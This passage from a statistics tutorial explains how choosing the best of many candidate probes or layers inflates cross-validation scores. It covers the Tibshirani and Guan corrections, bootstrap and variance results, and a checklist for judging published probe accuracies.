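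They also simulated 40 examples with 1,000 features, sometimes with no difference between the classes. Nearest shrunken centroids is a linear method related to difference in means, while nearest neighbours is strongly nonlinear. The table shows averages over 100 simulations using ten-fold cross-validation.

| Classifier | Signal | Lowest cross-validation error | Corrected error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
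| Nearest shrunken centroids | No | 0.384 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Nearest shrunken centroids | Yes | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| Linear support vector machine | No | 0.475 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| Linear support vector machine | Yes | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 0.430 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.200 | 0.297 | 0.251 |

The correction was too large in all three cases with a signal, and far too large for nearest neighbours without one. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspected that this was because each fold had only four examples. Using five folds instead reduced the corrected error for nearest neighbours without a signal to 0.524.

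A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the folds give independent scores, and let b be the true inflation. Each fold contains 1/K of the examples, so its scores are √K times as noisy and its lowest error is too low by √K × b on average. The overall winner's error, averaged over the folds, is the lowest cross-validation error, which is too low by b. The estimated inflation is the difference between the two, which averages (√K − 1) × b. The estimate is then correct with four folds, 24% too large with five, and 2.2 times too large with ten. For nearest neighbours without a signal, the estimate was 1.3 times too large with five folds and 2.1 times with ten. For shrunken centroids, it was only 1.1 times too large with ten folds, so the calculation doesn't fit every method.

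Tibshirani and Tibshirani concluded that inflation is a problem only when there are far more features than examples. But their simulations with many features used 40 examples, while the others used 400, so the smaller sample may explain much of the difference.

#### Guan's two corrections

Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, avoids both problems in that calculation. The first correction scores each fold's winner on the other folds, where luck in its own fold can't help it, and then divides by √K to allow for the extra noise in a single fold:

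Correction = (1/(K√K)) Σ [average error of fold k's winner in the other folds − its error in fold k]

In the three-layer example, the five differences are 2.5, 2.5, 6.25, 3.75 and 1.25 points. Their average is 3.25, and dividing by √5 gives 1.45, so the corrected error is about 20.5%. To use the method with a single validation set, the researcher randomly splits the 200 validation sentences into two halves and treats them as two folds, without refitting any probe.

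Dividing by √K is accurate when every candidate is either nearly tied with the best one or clearly worse. When the gaps are in between, it over-corrects slightly. For two probes with independent scores on 200 sentences and a true gap of 4 percentage points, the normal formulas give an inflation of 1.0 percentage points and an average correction of 1.2. For a gap of 8 points, the inflation is 0.2 points and the average correction is 0.6.

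The second correction adds artificial noise. Let Q be the list of validation errors, and draw a list of random numbers z with mean zero and the same covariance as the errors in Q. For a small constant α, such as 0.1, the method makes two noisy copies:

Choosing copy = Q + √α × z

Scoring copy = Q − z/√α

The covariance between the copies is the covariance of Q minus the covariance of z. These are equal, so the copies are uncorrelated. If Q is roughly normal, they are also independent, so we can use the choosing copy to pick the winner and the scoring copy to score it without bias. Guan's full version adds another noise term to both copies and averages over 100 draws. The resulting score is for a slightly randomised choice of probe, but in the simulations that choice was about as accurate as the usual one.

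Guan tested both methods on lasso logistic regressions with 100 examples, 2,000 features and five folds, repeating each setting 1,000 times:

| Setting | Lowest error | First correction | Second correction | Test error of the usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.445 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.500 |
| Signal, independent features | 0.359 | 0.406 | 0.402 | 0.408 |
| Signal, correlated features | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.192 |

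Both corrections removed most of the bias. Guan also used the bootstrap to build 90% intervals, which contained the true error in 87% to 97% of simulations across the settings tested. These intervals are widened at each end by 1/(√n log n), which is about 1.3 percentage points for 200 validation sentences.

Correction matters most when researchers compare methods with different amounts of tuning. In Guan's example, a method with five tuning parameters and an error of 0.06 may do worse on new data than a method with one tuning parameter and an error of 0.10.

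#### Bootstrapping the search

A researcher who selects by a covariance penalty has no folds to compare, but she can estimate the excess degrees of freedom with the parametric bootstrap described earlier. She repeats the whole search on about 200 sets of simulated labels, estimates the degrees of freedom of the whole search, and subtracts the average of the winners' usual degrees of freedom.

If the bootstrap estimate is 350 and the winners' average is 336, the excess is 14. With σ² = 0.4 and 1,000 sentences, the lowest estimate is too low by 2 × 0.4 × 14/1,000 ≈ 0.011. The simulation takes little compute for ridge probes because the 32 decompositions don't depend on the labels. It estimates only Fixed-X error, and the result depends on the probe she uses to generate the labels. If that probe makes two layers look more alike than they are, the simulated inflation will be too large.

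Tibshirani and Tibshirani describe a similar bootstrap for cross-validation, which resamples the examples and repeats it each time. With 100 resamples, 320 candidates and five folds, this takes 160,000 fits. Resampling duplicates some sentences, so the researcher must keep all copies of a sentence in the same fold.

### Why intervals from cross-validation are too narrow

Removing the inflation still leaves sampling error. Many people calculate a standard error for cross-validation by dividing the standard deviation of the n held-out losses by √n. This treats the losses as independent, but they are correlated because each example is used for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues found that the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide in the simulation mentioned earlier, where 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time.

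They also proved that, for least squares with normal noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted weights, and the residuals and weights are independent in this model. An unusually good cross-validation score is therefore no sign that the researcher's own probe is unusually good. The score estimates the average error of probes fitted to data sets like hers.

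O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score. For K-fold cross-validation, its leading part is:

Variance ≈ (V + T + 2C)/n

An example affects the score both when it is tested and through the models it helps to fit. V is the variance of the first effect, T is the variance of the second, and C is their covariance. The usual standard error includes only V. The missing part, T + 2C, can be positive or negative, so the usual interval can be too narrow or too wide. In one simulation, T + 2C made up 45% of the leading variance, so a correct interval would have been about 1.35 times as wide as the usual one.

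The missing part disappears for large samples if the score is the same smooth loss that the fit minimises, as with log loss for unpenalised logistic regression. This argument doesn't apply to accuracy or AUROC.

Bates and colleagues propose a method that gives wider intervals. They also call it nested cross-validation, but it is meant to estimate the variance of the score, whereas Varma and Simon's method keeps the test data out of the choice of model. In many of Bates and colleagues' examples, their method brought coverage close to the intended level, but it requires many more model fits.

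#### The number of folds and repeats

O'Connell and Speiser found that the leading variance usually doesn't depend on the number of folds, and that leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme under fairly general conditions. This contradicts the common belief that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets overlap so much.

AUROC calculated within folds is an exception, because it compares positive and negative examples only when they are in the same fold. With 500 examples of each class, five folds cover 50,000 of the 250,000 positive-negative pairs, and ten folds cover 25,000. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, five folds gave a lower variance than ten. Paired K-fold cross-validation covers all 250,000 pairs by dividing each class into five folds and holding out every combination of a positive and a negative fold, which takes 25 fits per candidate.

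Repeating cross-validation with new random folds makes the score more stable, but the spread between repeats measures only the effect of the splits. An error of "± 0.3 over ten random splits" does not measure how much the score would change with new sentences.

The theory assumes independent examples, and O'Connell and Speiser leave dependent data to future work. They tested it on a smoothing method with two input variables, not on probes with thousands of dimensions. For a grouped data set, a separate test set is easier to analyse. The researcher can resample whole groups from it with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and take the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. This method needs a few dozen groups to work well.

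### Designs that avoid picking a winner

If the researcher fixes the layer before looking at any scores, the reported score needs no correction for layer selection. *Shifting Mechanisms* did this by reusing the layer from the rest of its study. The researcher could also pick the layer using a different data set, or state a rule in advance, such as always using the layer halfway through the network. The fixed layer may not be the best one, but its score is unbiased if nothing else was selected.

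She can also report the accuracy for every layer. A reader may still pick out the highest score, so the confidence intervals should allow for that. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of layers. With 32 layers, 200 test sentences and 80% accuracy, it widens the 95% interval from about ±5.5 percentage points, for one layer chosen in advance, to about ±8.9, for all the layers at once.

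Another option is to summarise the curve of accuracy across layers with a number that doesn't depend on its peak. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, did this for probes that read a network's weights instead of its activations. The probes predicted which of 100 image classes a network had seen during fine-tuning. They compared their method with an earlier one, MVProbe, on a ResNet and three vision transformers. They chose each method's layer by validation accuracy and plotted the test accuracy of every layer. They also reported the median and minimum over the central 70% of layers. Each cell in the table gives their method's accuracy, then MVProbe's.

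| Network | Layer chosen on validation data | Median layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97.3% / 91.1% | 87.7% / 77.2% | 58.9% / 55.7% |
| SupViT | 96.5% / 92.4% | 86.3% / 78.6% | 67.2% / 64.1% |
| MAE | 85.2% / 81.2% | 73.9% / 65.3% | 57.4% / 55.4% |
| DINO | 79.1% / 77.9% | 71.2% / 65.9% | 59.9% / 54.6% |

A lucky choice of layer can't explain the improvement, because the median rose by 5 to 11 points. The median is also informative when the methods score similarly at their chosen layers. For DINO, the methods differ by 1.2 points at their chosen layers and by 5.3 points at the median.

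Shin and colleagues chose the central 70% because accuracy peaked there and fell towards both ends, so the range depends partly on the results. The minimum tends to be too low for the same reason that the maximum tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of layers. The median is much less sensitive to luck.

### Which method to use

The best method depends mainly on how many independent units the researcher has. If the sentences are unrelated, each one counts as a unit. The cut-offs below are rough.

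| Independent units | Candidates | Related examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 or more | Any number | None | Separate training, validation and test sets |
| 500 to 3,000 | Up to several hundred | None | Nested cross-validation |
| 500 to 3,000 | Many, with saved scores but no practical way to refit | None | Guan's correction |
| 50 to 500 | About ten | None | Layer fixed in advance, with nested cross-validation for the penalty |
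| 50 or more groups | As for the same number of single sentences | Within groups | The same method, with whole groups in each fold |
| Fewer than 20 groups | One | Within groups | Layer and penalty fixed in advance, leaving out one group at a time and reporting every group's score |

A reader can use the following checklist to judge a published probe score:

1. Find out what the researchers held out. If the claim is about new templates, people or topics, the test set should contain new ones.
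2. Count the independent units in the test set, such as people or templates.
3. Count everything the researchers tried, including layers, token positions, penalties, probe types and preliminary runs.
4. Check which data decided the winner. If the reported score comes from the same data, compare the claimed advantage with the inflation expected for that many candidates and test examples.
5. Look for steps that used the labels before the split, such as selecting features or removing examples that were hard to classify.
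6. Check whether the baseline had the same amount of tuning. A probe chosen from 320 candidates has an unfair advantage over a baseline with one setting.
7. Read what the error bars measure. Variation between random seeds or splits doesn't show how much the score would change with new examples.
8. Look at the neighbouring layers. If a result appears at one layer and disappears at the layers on either side, it needs confirmation on new data.
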